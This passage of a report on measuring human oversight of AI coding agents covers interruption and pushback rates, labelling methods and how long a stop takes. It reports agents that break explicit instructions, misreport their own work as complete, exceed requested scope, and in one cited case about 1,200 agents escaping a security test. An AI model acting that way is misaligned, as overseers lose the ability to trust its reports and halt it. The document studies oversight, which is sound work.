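Most of the analysis doesn't require names. Clustering by user needs only a stable code for each person. Claude Code normally supplies a random identifier for each installation, though someone with two computers will have two identifiers. The employer can remove email addresses when the data arrives, keep message text only for the sample that someone will classify, and report results by team.

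Asking permission is fairer to participants, but it changes who is in the data. SWE-chat includes only developers who opted in, and the researchers removed personal details and passwords before releasing the data. The volunteers were early adopters working on public projects, and they may watch their agents more or less closely than employees who would have declined.

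## Classifying why people intervened

A log can show that a programmer pressed Escape and what the agent had just done, but often not why she pressed it. She may have stopped the agent because it was ruining a file or because it had already given her what she needed. The invented company has to sort its 320 interruptions by reason before it can treat them as evidence about the agent's errors.

### Reasons that published data give

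Anthropic sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code and listed the common reasons:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing or committing | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

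The last three reasons, which account for 19% of interruptions, are not agent errors, so agent errors could explain at most 81%. The table isn't enough to set a useful minimum, because the listed reasons cover only 68% of interruptions and the two largest groups mix agent errors with other causes. For example, an agent missing context may have had no way to know it, and a slow agent may be waiting for a slow test suite.

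The agent could have got some of the missing context by asking for it. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to clarify a vague request 13% of the time and to ask for missing credentials or access 12% of the time. If a version asked more often, users might interrupt it less to supply missing context, even if its code was no better.

Claude produced these categories by reading each interruption with the surrounding session and grouping similar reasons. Staff then merged some groups and edited their names. Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy constraints. This kind of grouping is a good way to discover reasons, but a second run on new data might draw the boundaries differently, so comparing two quarters requires fixed categories.

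Developers describe their own reasons differently, often as complaints about the agent. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% said they intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had requested. But these are percentages of developers, not interventions, so someone who stopped an agent once for going in the wrong direction and fifty times because it had done enough would still add to the 65%. People may also remember an agent's failures better than stops that caused them no trouble.

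The best account of why people intervene outside coding comes from *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, in which Guo and colleagues had 20 participants carry out 400 web tasks with an agent and then explain why they had stepped in. Some corrected errors, such as a click on the wrong element or a loop of useless actions. Others stepped in over preferences, sometimes ones they had never stated, as when a shopper thinks to name a toothpaste brand only after seeing what the agent is about to buy. People also helped with pages the agent couldn't operate, and some took over before anything had gone wrong because they feared a mistake they couldn't undo. The paper doesn't report what share of interventions each reason accounts for. Anthropic's list doesn't include precautionary stops, which may be more common where actions are hard to reverse.

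### A codebook, and some cases that test it

A codebook is a list of categories with rules for assigning them. The reasons above suggest seven categories:

| Reason | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent error | The agent acted wrongly, given what the user had told it and what it could have checked | It edits a file the user told it to leave alone |
| Faulty request | The agent did what the user asked, but the user had misstated or left out something | The user names the wrong function |
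| Changed goal | The user wanted the result when asking for it, then changed their mind | Visitors no longer need accounts |
| Delay or obstacle | A tool, network or website held the agent up | A captcha blocks the page |
| Precaution | The user stopped the agent before a risky step, with no error so far | An email is about to go out |
| Nothing wrong | The user had enough help, or wanted to do the next step | The user runs the tests personally |
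| Cannot tell | The record doesn't support any of the above | The user presses Escape and leaves |

The reason for an intervention needs its own field, separate from the kind of intervention. Kim and colleagues sort users' reactions into "corrected", "rejected", "interrupted", "redirected" and "none". A user who presses Escape to correct the agent fits both "interrupted" and "corrected", so the labeller has to leave one out. Baumann and colleagues avoid this by applying their pushback labels only to messages that are not interruptions.

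Rules about what doesn't count matter just as much. Kim and colleagues don't count it as pushback when a user adds information that the agent could not have had. Anthropic's classification could have put the same message in its largest group if the user had pressed Escape first.

Suppose a user asks the agent to delete the function parse_date, watches it do so, presses Escape and writes, "Sorry, I meant parse_time." The agent did what it was asked, so this is an interruption caused by a faulty request. The classification is less clear if forty other files used parse_date and the agent deleted it without a warning. A quick search would have suggested that the request was a mistake, so under the rule about what the agent could have checked, this is an agent error. Careful people may still disagree, so the codebook should include an example of each case.

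A faulty request can also be hard to distinguish from a changed goal. "I meant" suggests a faulty request and "actually, let's" suggests a changed goal, but many users write neither. If labellers can't separate the two reliably, the company can merge them and lose little, since neither is an agent error.

In another case, a user stops an agent that has been running for ten minutes. The reason is a delay if the test suite takes that long, but an agent error if the agent has run the same failing command six times. The conversation may look identical either way, so the labeller needs the list of tool calls.

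Users can also be wrong about the agent's work. For example, a programmer might stop an edit that looks wrong, then read it properly and ask the agent to carry on. The labeller can recognise this mistake only if the sample includes the messages after the stop. If the user presses Escape and closes the terminal, there are no later messages, and the labeller should choose "cannot tell". The company should publish the share of events with that label instead of dividing them among the other reasons.

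### Labelling by people, then by a model

Two people can label a few hundred events by hand, and a language model can label the rest. The work goes in this order:

1. Draw a random sample of events, with the turn before each one, the tool calls and the messages that followed.
2. Have two people read about 100 events separately, describe the reasons in their own words and combine their descriptions into a draft codebook.
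3. Apply the draft to new events, paying most attention to those that fit nowhere, and split, merge or reword categories until the changes stop.
4. Have both people label a fresh sample without seeing each other's answers. Measure how often they agree, then have them settle their differences to produce reference labels.
5. Have a model label the same sample and compare its answers with the reference labels.
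6. Fix the version of the model and its instructions, label the remaining events, and repeat the human check whenever the model, the product or the mix of users changes.

In step 5, Baumann and colleagues tried a range of models with several wordings of the instructions and kept the combination that best matched expert labels. This is sensible, but the chosen combination's score on those labels will be somewhat too high, because luck helped it come out on top. A fair estimate requires reference labels that weren't used to choose it.

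Agreement in step 4 is easy to overstate when one category is much more common than the others. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Suppose two people sort 100 interruptions into "agent error" and "other" and agree on 92. If each of them used each label 50 times, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.84. If each instead labeled only 6 interruptions "other", and only 2 of those were the same, they still agree on 92 interruptions, but chance agreement is 88.7% and kappa is 0.29.

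Tang and colleagues reported only percentage agreement in their study of developers' objections, since kappa can be low when some categories are much more common than others, even if labellers usually agree. But the low kappa is a justified warning for anyone interested in the rare category, because when one labeller chose "other", their colleague usually chose "agent error". It is best to publish both figures, with agreement for each category.

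### What developers objected to

The study by Tang and colleagues is the largest application of such a procedure to coding agents. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, about 12,200 of them from agents inside code editors and 8,300 from agents in a terminal. Some sessions came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and the rest were chat histories that developers had published with their code. A language model searched each session as a whole for objections, because a complaint in the eighth turn may make sense only alongside an instruction in the third. The model had to support every episode with quotations.

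The model extracted 29,896 records. In a second pass, the same model checked whether the quotations supported each claim and rejected 13,778 records, or 46%. In 58% of the rejected records, the claim depended on something the log didn't show. Most often, the model had claimed that the agent didn't do something it may have done outside the recorded chat. Most of the other rejected records were criticisms of the agent that no developer had made. Without the second pass, the count of episodes would have been 85% higher.

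When Tang and colleagues removed the definitions of eight kinds of invalid record from the second pass's instructions, the share of records the model kept rose from 56% to 74%. They examined 30 of the newly kept records by hand and found that 27 were wrong. Two experts reviewed 200 records that passed the full check and judged 93% to be genuine.

The 16,118 remaining episodes fall into seven types of symptom:

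| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% | Kept asking for confirmation after the developer told it not to |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Declared a feature complete while a database column was missing |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
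| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | Blamed outdated settings for errors in the code |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Changed a slide's shape when asked why it was landscape |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | Used the syntax of a different command line |

The shares add up to about 130% because 30% of episodes have more than one symptom. They depend on where people use the agent. The agent breaks instructions in 49% of terminal episodes and 32% of editor episodes, while faulty code appears in 8% of terminal episodes and 23% of editor episodes. The two settings also differ in agents and tasks, so the interface may not explain these differences. Still, a company whose programmers move from editors to terminals should expect different complaints even if its agents stay the same.

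The causes are less informative. Tang and colleagues attribute 36.49% of episodes to a failure to follow instructions, 15.36% to an underspecified request, 11.11% to acting before gathering enough information, 9.47% to expanding the scope, 4.30% to losing track of earlier context and 2.44% to default habits that overrode a stated preference. In the remaining 26.85%, they could not determine the cause. (The total exceeds 100% because some episodes have two causes.)

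The largest cause is a residual category for cases where the agent ignored a clear instruction and the log shows no more specific reason, which nearly restates the symptom. Together with the undetermined cases, it covers 63% of episodes, so for most complaints the study records what went wrong but not why. The cause is unknown for about half of the faulty code and half of the misreported work, often because the evidence is in files or test results that the chat doesn't show. Some complaints followed underspecified requests, so they are not plainly the agent's fault.

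People also agreed less about causes than about symptoms. Two researchers who labelled 100 episodes gave exactly the same symptoms in 79% of cases and the same causes in 65%. The model matched the labels they settled on together in 84% of cases for symptoms and 72% for causes, with a 95% interval of 63% to 80% for causes. An exact match is a strict test when an episode can have several labels, but a change of a few percentage points in a cause's share could easily come from the labelling. Symptoms are therefore a safer basis for comparisons over time, such as Tang and colleagues' finding that broken instructions grew as a share of episodes while the overall rate fell.

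In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust, and in 8.44% the agent caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of them, a developer complained that the agent's changes to a cloud login system had destroyed user data. Five of the 11 affected something outside the project, compared with about 3% of the easily reversed cases. The severity labels are the least reliable in the study, because the model matched the researchers in only 64% of cases. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second model, the two models disagreed mainly over whether an episode had only wasted effort or had also caused minor damage, so the 8.44% is approximate.

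Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.49%, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety depends on developers' oversight. That may be true, but these percentages only weakly support it, because an episode entered the data only if a developer objected. The data therefore omit mistakes that an agent caught before anyone complained and takeovers that nobody mentioned in the chat.

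### Correcting a share for label error

A model that mislabels some events can distort a share badly, especially a small one. Two numbers from the comparison with human labels describe its errors. *Sensitivity* is the proportion of events truly in a category that the model puts there, and *specificity* is the proportion of other events that it correctly leaves out. The share that the model reports consists of the true cases it finds plus the other events it wrongly includes:

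*observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)*

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

*true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Suppose a model labels user messages as pushback or not, with sensitivity 0.85 and specificity 0.90. If it labels 45% of messages as pushback, close to the rate Baumann and colleagues report, the corrected share is 0.35 ÷ 0.75, or 46.7%. The two shares are similar because the missed cases and false alarms nearly cancel out.

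If the same model puts 12% of messages in a rarer category, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the share corrected for the model's errors is 0.02 ÷ 0.75, or 2.7%. In 1,000 messages, about 27 belong in that category. The model finds 23 of them and wrongly adds 97 of the other 973, so about four in five of the 120 messages it labels are false alarms.

Classification errors also distort trends in small categories. If the observed share falls from 12% to 11%, the corrected share falls by about half, from 2.7% to 1.3%. At an observed 9%, the formula gives a negative share, which is impossible, so the specificity is probably above 0.90.

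The correction is only as accurate as the two estimates it uses. If the specificity of 0.90 comes from 200 human-labelled messages, its 95% interval runs from about 0.86 to 0.94. Over that range, an observed share of 45% corresponds to a true share between 44% and 49%, but an observed share of 12% corresponds to one between 0% and 8%. When a reason is rare, reducing false alarms, as Tang and colleagues did with their second pass, improves the estimate more than labelling another million messages with the same model.

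Sensitivity is hard to estimate for rare reasons. If a reason accounts for 3% of events, a random sample of 300 will contain only about nine cases of it. The company can have people check extra events that the model assigned to that reason, as long as it then weights the results to match the original proportions. Both estimates also have to come from the same kind of session as the data, because a model tested on terminal sessions may make different mistakes on sessions from a code editor.

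Overall accuracy can't replace these two numbers. A model that never assigned the 3% reason to anything would be 97% accurate on it but find none of the cases. Tang and colleagues publish a single accuracy figure for all the symptoms, so nobody can use it to correct the 11.56% for misdiagnosed projects. For each category, a company should publish how many human-labelled cases the model found and how many other events it wrongly included.

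## How often people intervene: the published figures

Published intervention rates range from under 5% to over half, largely because they count different events. The figures below come from three groups. Anthropic studied its own staff and users of its Claude Code product. Baumann and colleagues analysed the SWE-chat sessions, which open-source developers volunteered. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. OpenAI updated the report in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes the update.

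| Who and when | Event | Divided by | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users, late 2025 to early 2026 | Interruption | Turns | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced users | Anthropic |
| The same users | Full auto-approve in use | Sessions | About 20% for new users, over 40% for experienced users | Anthropic |
| Anthropic staff, August to December 2025 | "Human interventions" | Sessions | 5.4 per session, falling to 3.3 | Anthropic |
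| Open-source developers using Claude Code, January to September 2026 | Interruption | Turns | 4.5% | Baumann and colleagues |
| The same developers | Pushback | Turns | 45.7% | Baumann and colleagues |
| The same developers | Interruption or pushback | Turns | 50.2% | Baumann and colleagues |
| OpenAI researchers, six months of 2026 | At least one intervention | Successful 4–8 hour tasks | Over half | OpenAI |
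| OpenAI researchers, March and October 2026 | Success with no intervention | 2–4 hour tasks | 23%, rising to 46% | EconoTimes |

The hours in the last two rows are estimates of how long a person would need for the task. The agent's own running time may be much shorter.

### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic compared Claude Code users by how many interactive sessions they had run, including only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Those with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which removes all permission prompts, in roughly 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

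The people who give the agent more freedom also stop it more often. Anthropic's explanation is that as people gain experience, they move from approving actions to watching the agent, and they may also get better at judging when to step in.

The wider use of full auto-approve probably accounts for only part of the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9%. As a rough calculation, suppose people interrupt at one fixed rate with full auto-approve and at another without it, whatever their experience, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. If a fifth of sessions use full auto-approve when the overall rate is 5%, and two fifths do when it is 9%, people would have to interrupt at a rate of 21% with the setting and 1% without it, which is an implausibly large gap. Supervision may have changed more than these figures suggest, though, because someone who writes standing rules to approve most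 commands has also moved from approving to watching without using full auto-approve.

Anthropic acknowledges two other explanations. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code's default settings at the time also pushed newcomers towards approving each action. Anthropic notes elsewhere that one way to remove the approval prompts was an option with "dangerously" in its name, which may have deterred cautious beginners. Claude Code made auto mode the default in August 2026, so the figures for new users may no longer describe people who start today.

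Longer turns could also help explain why experienced users interrupt a larger share of turns. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that a prompt from a novice in the subject typically led to about 5 actions and a prompt from an expert to about 12. If new users' turns also averaged 5 actions and experienced users' turns 12, interruptions would rise from 5% to 9% of turns but fall from 10 to 7.5 per 1,000 actions.

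The experienced group is also unusual. Anthropic published the study on February 18, 2026, so anyone who signed up after September 19 and reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five sessions a day. People who tried Claude Code and gave up appear only among the newcomers. Some of the heaviest users may have interrupted 9% of turns from their first week, in which case experience didn't change their behavior.

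### Fewer interventions among Anthropic's staff

The average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's employees fell by 39% between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of difficulty and judged whether each task had succeeded.

The rise in success makes this better evidence of improvement than a falling intervention rate alone, because employees' results wouldn't obviously get better if they had merely stopped checking. But the success rate doesn't rule out less careful checking, since a model that judges success from a session can miss the same errors as the user.

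The two figures also cover different sessions, since the intervention count is an average over all of them and the success rate covers only the most difficult. If employees gave Claude many more small jobs, interventions per session could fall without any change on hard tasks. Interventions per session on the hardest tasks would be more useful to compare with the success rate.

The "interventions" counted here evidently include much more than interruptions. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's later study, and a user who interrupted 9% of turns would need 60 turns to reach 5.4 interruptions. If the count includes ordinary follow-up messages, employees could have lowered it by writing fuller instructions at the start. They also aren't typical users, since *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) counts them among the earliest adopters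 of AI.

### Complaints in open-source projects

The September 2026 version of SWE-chat contains almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and more than 700 public code repositories. The developers had installed a tool from the company Entire that saves their agent sessions alongside their code. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code, and Baumann and colleagues used only those for the rates in the table, to make the rates comparable with Anthropic's.

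Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back on 45.7%. The pushback labels exclude interruptions, so users did one or the other in 50.2% of turns. Both rates stayed fairly level from January to September, though that period includes only a few weeks after auto mode became Claude Code's default.

SWE-chat's interruption rate is lower than Anthropic's figure for new users, even though its volunteers are early adopters. Their median turn lasted about 20 seconds, compared with about 45 seconds in Anthropic's study, so they had less time to interrupt. SWE-chat also leaves out sessions that never led to a commit. The lower rate therefore doesn't mean that the volunteers watch less closely.

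In 14.7% of the interrupted turns, the user stopped the agent just as it was about to start carrying out its plan (see the section on recording). These weren't necessarily emergency stops, because a user who steps in at that point is still deciding what the agent should do. This fits a finding from Anthropic's later study that, in an average session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

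Pushback is common even in sessions that go well. SWE-chat sessions average about 13 user messages, so a 46% pushback rate means roughly six complaints per session. Yet the model that rated the sessions gave 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100 for success. Many of these complaints are therefore part of steering the agent to a result the user accepts.

The count depends heavily on the definition. The objections Tang and colleagues counted come to only about 0.8 per session. One of their episodes can cover several messages, and their second pass removed nearly half of the records. These choices probably explain most of the sevenfold difference between the studies, so a company can compare its own rate with either figure only if it uses that study's counting rule.

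The labels behind the 45.7% are also imperfect. Baumann and colleagues' model matched expert labels on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 messages. The true rate would be about 25% if all the errors were false alarms and about 67% if they were all missed complaints. The errors partly cancel out, so the true rate is probably much closer to 46% than to either extreme. Some false alarms may come from an instruction telling the model to lean towards pushback in uncertain cases if the message contains words such as "undo" or "wrong". An analyst can correct the rate using the paper's breakdown of the errors.

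### Do people object less when the agent writes everything?

Baumann and colleagues sorted sessions by who wrote the committed code. The human wrote all of it in 25% of sessions, and human and agent shared the work in 34%. In the other 41%, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, which the paper calls "vibe coding". Users pushed back on about 46% of turns in all three groups, and their interruption rates ranged only from 3.5% to 5.2%. Pushback varied much more by kind of work, and reached 74% in work on user interfaces, for instance.

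So people who leave all the coding to the agent still pay some attention. But a user can report that a page crashes without reading the code, so a steady pushback rate doesn't show that people check everything that matters. Baumann and colleagues used a program to scan the code for security weaknesses before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 in commits written entirely by humans. This fourfold gap isn't a precise measure of carelessness, because a single rule about project settings produced a third of all the warnings and the projects may differ in other ways. Still, vibe coders pushed back about as often as other users while committing more of these weaknesses.

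Another measure of supervision is how much agent code users keep. Of the lines agents wrote, 59.4% were committed, and users deleted about 30% without replacing them. The share committed was 65.0% in vibe-coding sessions and 55.9% in sessions where the human and agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher share could result from better code or less scrutiny.

The overall figure was only 44.3% in the first release of SWE-chat in April. The collection more than tripled in size between the two releases, and Claude Code's share of it fell from 85% to 69%. The rise may therefore reflect a change in users and agents as well as better code. Rates of interruption and pushback showed no matching fall.

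### How often the agent asks first

The two studies of Claude Code differ on how often it stops to ask the user a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found questions in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, which is below the interruption rate they measured. They called the difference from Anthropic's result surprising.

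The most likely reason is that the studies count different things as a question. The SWE-chat paper's example of a question is a call to AskUserQuestion, a tool that presents the user with a set of options. The whole collection has 8,601 such calls and about 229,000 user messages, or 3.8 calls per 100 messages, which is close to the reported rate. A count of tool calls misses questions that the agent asks in the text of its reply, such as "Which login library would you like?"

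Anthropic had Claude read completed turns and classify why the agent had stopped, a method that can detect questions asked in ordinary text. Its categories are also broad. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and another 21% of stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results. The studies covered different users and periods too, and the product may have changed between them.

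The kind of task affects this rate too. In SWE-chat, agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written and in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. To judge whether its agent asks enough, a product team should compare questions with interruptions on the same kind of task, and include questions the agent asks in plain text.

### What 13 million Copilot sessions can show

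The largest dataset on coding agents contains little information about interventions. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) covers 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from the first week of June 2026, with 3.2 million users and 95.1 million turns, all in the United States. The logs record when each call to the model or a tool happened, how long it took and whether it succeeded. To protect privacy, they omit the text of prompts, the model's replies and the code.

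Without that text, nobody can identify pushback or reliably distinguish a turn that the user stopped from one that crashed.

One of the headline figures in Liu and colleagues' study is that the agent initiated 87% of the calls to the model. The study counts the first call in each turn as initiated by the user and all later calls in that turn as initiated by the agent, so the percentage depends only on the number of calls per turn. It doesn't measure how little help the agent needs, because it would be the same if every user message were a complaint.

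Tool failures are one sign of trouble in the logs that doesn't depend on anyone watching. They occurred in 9% of turns, and the agent then typically tried again by itself. If a company's interruption rate fell while its tool failure rate stayed the same, the company would have some reason to doubt that the agent had become more reliable. But many serious mistakes cause no tool failure, such as an edit that runs without errors but does the wrong thing.

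The study is most useful for its turn lengths, which are needed to convert interruptions per turn into interruptions per hour. The median Copilot turn lasted 63 seconds, but a few very long turns raised the mean to 396 seconds. If Copilot users interrupted 4.5% of turns, as in SWE-chat, the correct hourly rate would be 0.41 interruptions per agent-hour, using the mean. Using the median would wrongly give 2.6. For the same reason, Anthropic's median of 45 seconds can't be used to convert its 5% and 9% into hourly rates.

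Rates per session can also depend on the day of the week. Copilot sessions contained about 23 to 29 tool calls on weekdays and 28 to 34 at weekends. Users have more actions to object to in a longer session, so a comparison between two periods should include the same number of weekends in each.

### Research tasks completed without help

OpenAI's November figures give the share of research tasks that agents completed both successfully and without human intervention. According to EconoTimes, that share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026 for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

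In its September report, OpenAI judged success with an "agentic classifier", an AI system that sorts tasks by outcome, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated its methodology for the November comparison, so the figures from the two reports do not form a single series. The meaning of "without intervention" also depends on whether ordinary messages count as intervention, for example when a researcher answers the agent's question about which dataset to use. The 46% is hard to interpret without knowing whether OpenAI counted such messages and how it handled uncertain outcomes.

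Even with a clear rule, the 46% is not an intervention rate. It is the product of two quantities:

*share completed unaided = success rate × share of successes with no intervention*

If agents had succeeded at 60% of tasks in both months, the share of successes with no intervention would have had to double, from 38% to 77%. If that share had instead stayed at 50%, the success rate would have had to double, from 46% to 92%. The published totals are consistent with both possibilities. Publishing the success rate and the share of successes with no intervention separately would show whether researchers stepped in less often or agents finished more of their tasks.

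The agent succeeded with help on some of the other 54% of tasks. Readers can easily miss this distinction. For example, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without intervention on 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users. The summary of Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) says that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks", although people may have helped them complete some of that 75%.

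A change in the mix of tasks could also have raised the overall success rate. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, compared with 25% for the coding work. If OpenAI's researchers gave agents only these two kinds of task, raising the share of monitoring from 20% to 40% would lift the overall rate from 36% to 47%, even if agents got no better at either. Something like this may have happened, because OpenAI reported in September that the use of agents for monitoring grew notably between January and August. The company also cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate.

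### Evidence from outside coding

Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies build on its models. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Others came from areas such as customer service, sales and finance, each of which made up no more than a few percent.

Claude classified 73% of the calls as having some form of human involvement. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom.

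These percentages are upper limits, because Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript may contain a person's message only because the agent is analysing it. The percentages also include involvement that isn't intervention, such as an employee approving every email without reading it.

About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Some of these may have taken place in tests. Pushback after an irreversible action comes too late to prevent it, so a low pushback rate is less reassuring for these actions than for coding.

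Anthropic also doubts that users in other fields will move from approving each action to watching the agent work as readily as programmers do, because checking an agent's legal or medical work may take as much expertise as doing it. The 5% and 9% rates are therefore poor benchmarks for an agent that drafts contracts.

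## How much an agent does before a stop takes effect

An intervention rate measures how often people stop an agent, but not how much the agent does first. Two teams could each interrupt 5% of turns, even if one catches bad edits after one tool call and the other after fifty. The difference matters most when the agent's actions are hard to undo.

### Five stages of delay

Five things have to happen between an agent's mistake and the moment it is idle:

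1. The error becomes visible, for example when a wrong edit appears on the screen.
2. The user notices it.
3. The user decides to step in and presses a key or types a message.
4. The software receives the stop.
5. Actions already under way finish or end early.

The first stage can be the longest. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) describes a Claude Code session in which a shell command wrote an invisible character into a text file. The user found out days later, when the version-control software began treating the file as binary, and by then the backups also contained the damaged file.

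The total delay gives a rough estimate of how much the agent did in the meantime:

*actions completed = total delay × actions per second × number of parallel agents*

Suppose an agent makes one tool call every 4 seconds and its error is visible immediately. The user takes 20 seconds to notice the error and 5 to act, and the software takes another 3 to halt the agent. In those 28 seconds, the agent completes 7 tool calls, and four agents working in parallel complete 28 calls. If the user is away for 10 minutes, a single agent completes 150 calls in that time.

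There can be many more than four agents. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal security test in July 2026 and that 700 of them compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. At the pace in the example, 700 agents would make 4,900 calls in 28 seconds.

The formula counts tool calls but does not measure the harm they cause. Some of the seven calls may only read files, while a single call can run a script that deletes a thousand files. The formula also assumes that one stop reaches every agent.

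The invented company's agents made a tool call every 12 seconds in the first quarter and every 9 seconds in the second. With a 28-second delay before a stop takes effect, 2.3 calls would run in the first quarter and 3.1 in the second. Each delayed stop would therefore let a third more calls run, even though interruptions per hour fell by almost half.

Researchers can use logs to measure two parts of the delay. The first is the time from the first wrong tool call, which a labeller has to identify, to the keypress. The second is the time from the keypress to the end of the last action. An average over these stops overstates how quickly people catch errors, because an error that nobody noticed has no keypress to measure.

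### Which stage to shorten

The table changes one thing at a time in the worked example:

| Change | Delay | Calls by one agent | Calls by four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 s | 7 | 28 |
| The software halts instantly | 25 s | 6.3 | 25 |
| The user acts in half the time | 25.5 s | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| The user notices in half the time | 18 s | 4.5 | 18 |
| The agent works at half speed | 28 s | 3.5 | 14 |

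Making the software halt instantly prevents less than one call per agent, even if the user is away for ten minutes. Helping the user notice sooner prevents more. Halt time matters more when the user is watching closely. If they notice in 2 seconds and act in 1, the 3-second halt is half of the total delay.

Running the agent at half speed saves the most calls in the table, but it would also slow down every good turn. It is better to slow the agent only once something looks wrong, while the user works out what is happening. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this kind of gradual response, from throttling and pausing the agent to isolating and finally terminating it.

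Research on automated cars gives some idea of how long people need to take over. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) describes a driving-simulator experiment in which 26 people took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when the car prompted them to. The user's 25 seconds in the worked example is near the top of that range. But the experiment measured time from a prompt, and an agent usually gives no signal when it makes a mistake. The driving figures are therefore a better guide to how fast people can answer a permission prompt than to how fast they notice a bad edit. The user may be in another window when the edit appears, and has to read code to judge it.

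People can also see a danger and still not stop it. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Perez writes that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. The man later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents can't show that the campaign caused the faster response, but the first shows how long the third stage can last even when people can see the hazard and reach the button.

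Trained professionals also hesitate. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to break off and try again. An agent's user has more reason to act than a passer-by at an escalator, because the work is their own. But like the pilots, they may hope the problem will resolve itself.

### What a stop reaches

When a user stops an agent, the harness cancels the response the model is generating, so an unfinished tool request never runs. If a command is already running, the harness has to end that process and any others it started. Docker's *Background Jobs Tool*, for example, documents a stop call that also ends a job's child processes.

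An agent may have other work in progress that the main stop key doesn't reach. Anthropic documents separate controls for each kind of work in Claude Code:

| Work in progress | What ends it |
|---|---|
| The current response or tool call | Escape |
| Subagents running in the background | A different key combination, pressed twice within three seconds |
| A command running in the background | Stopping it from the task list, or exiting Claude Code |

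Background work is common because Claude Code runs most subagents in the background by default. If a subagent asks for permission and the user presses Escape, this refuses only that call, and the subagent keeps running. When an ordinary command reaches its time limit, Claude Code usually moves it to the background instead of ending it, and in a local session it can then run indefinitely. A user can therefore end the turn while a script from earlier in the session is still changing files.

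Pressing Escape in Claude Code can also start new work because, according to Anthropic, it interrupts the turn and immediately sends any messages the user has queued. A programmer who queued "now deploy it", then saw a mistake and pressed Escape to stop the edit, would also start the deployment.

Stopping an agent does not recall a request that has already reached an outside service, and the user may not know whether the service acted on it. In one of Yan's cases, part of a Codex application reported an error after another part had already completed the change. The error led to a retry, which duplicated the work.

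An immediate stop isn't always the safest. Perez points out that operators shut down a chemical plant in a set order because an abrupt halt can cause an explosion or a leak. Similarly, a user who stops an agent halfway through converting a database might leave half the records in the old format and half in the new. Letting the agent finish its current step may do less damage, even though it lengthens the delay. Either way, somebody still has to repair what the agent did before the stop.

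### Telling the software or telling the model

Pressing Escape stops the agent through the harness, so it takes effect whatever the model would have done next. A typed "stop" may be only another message for the model to read and follow. Claude Code holds such a message until running tool calls finish, so a model that has just started a two-minute test run won't see it for two minutes, and may not obey it then.

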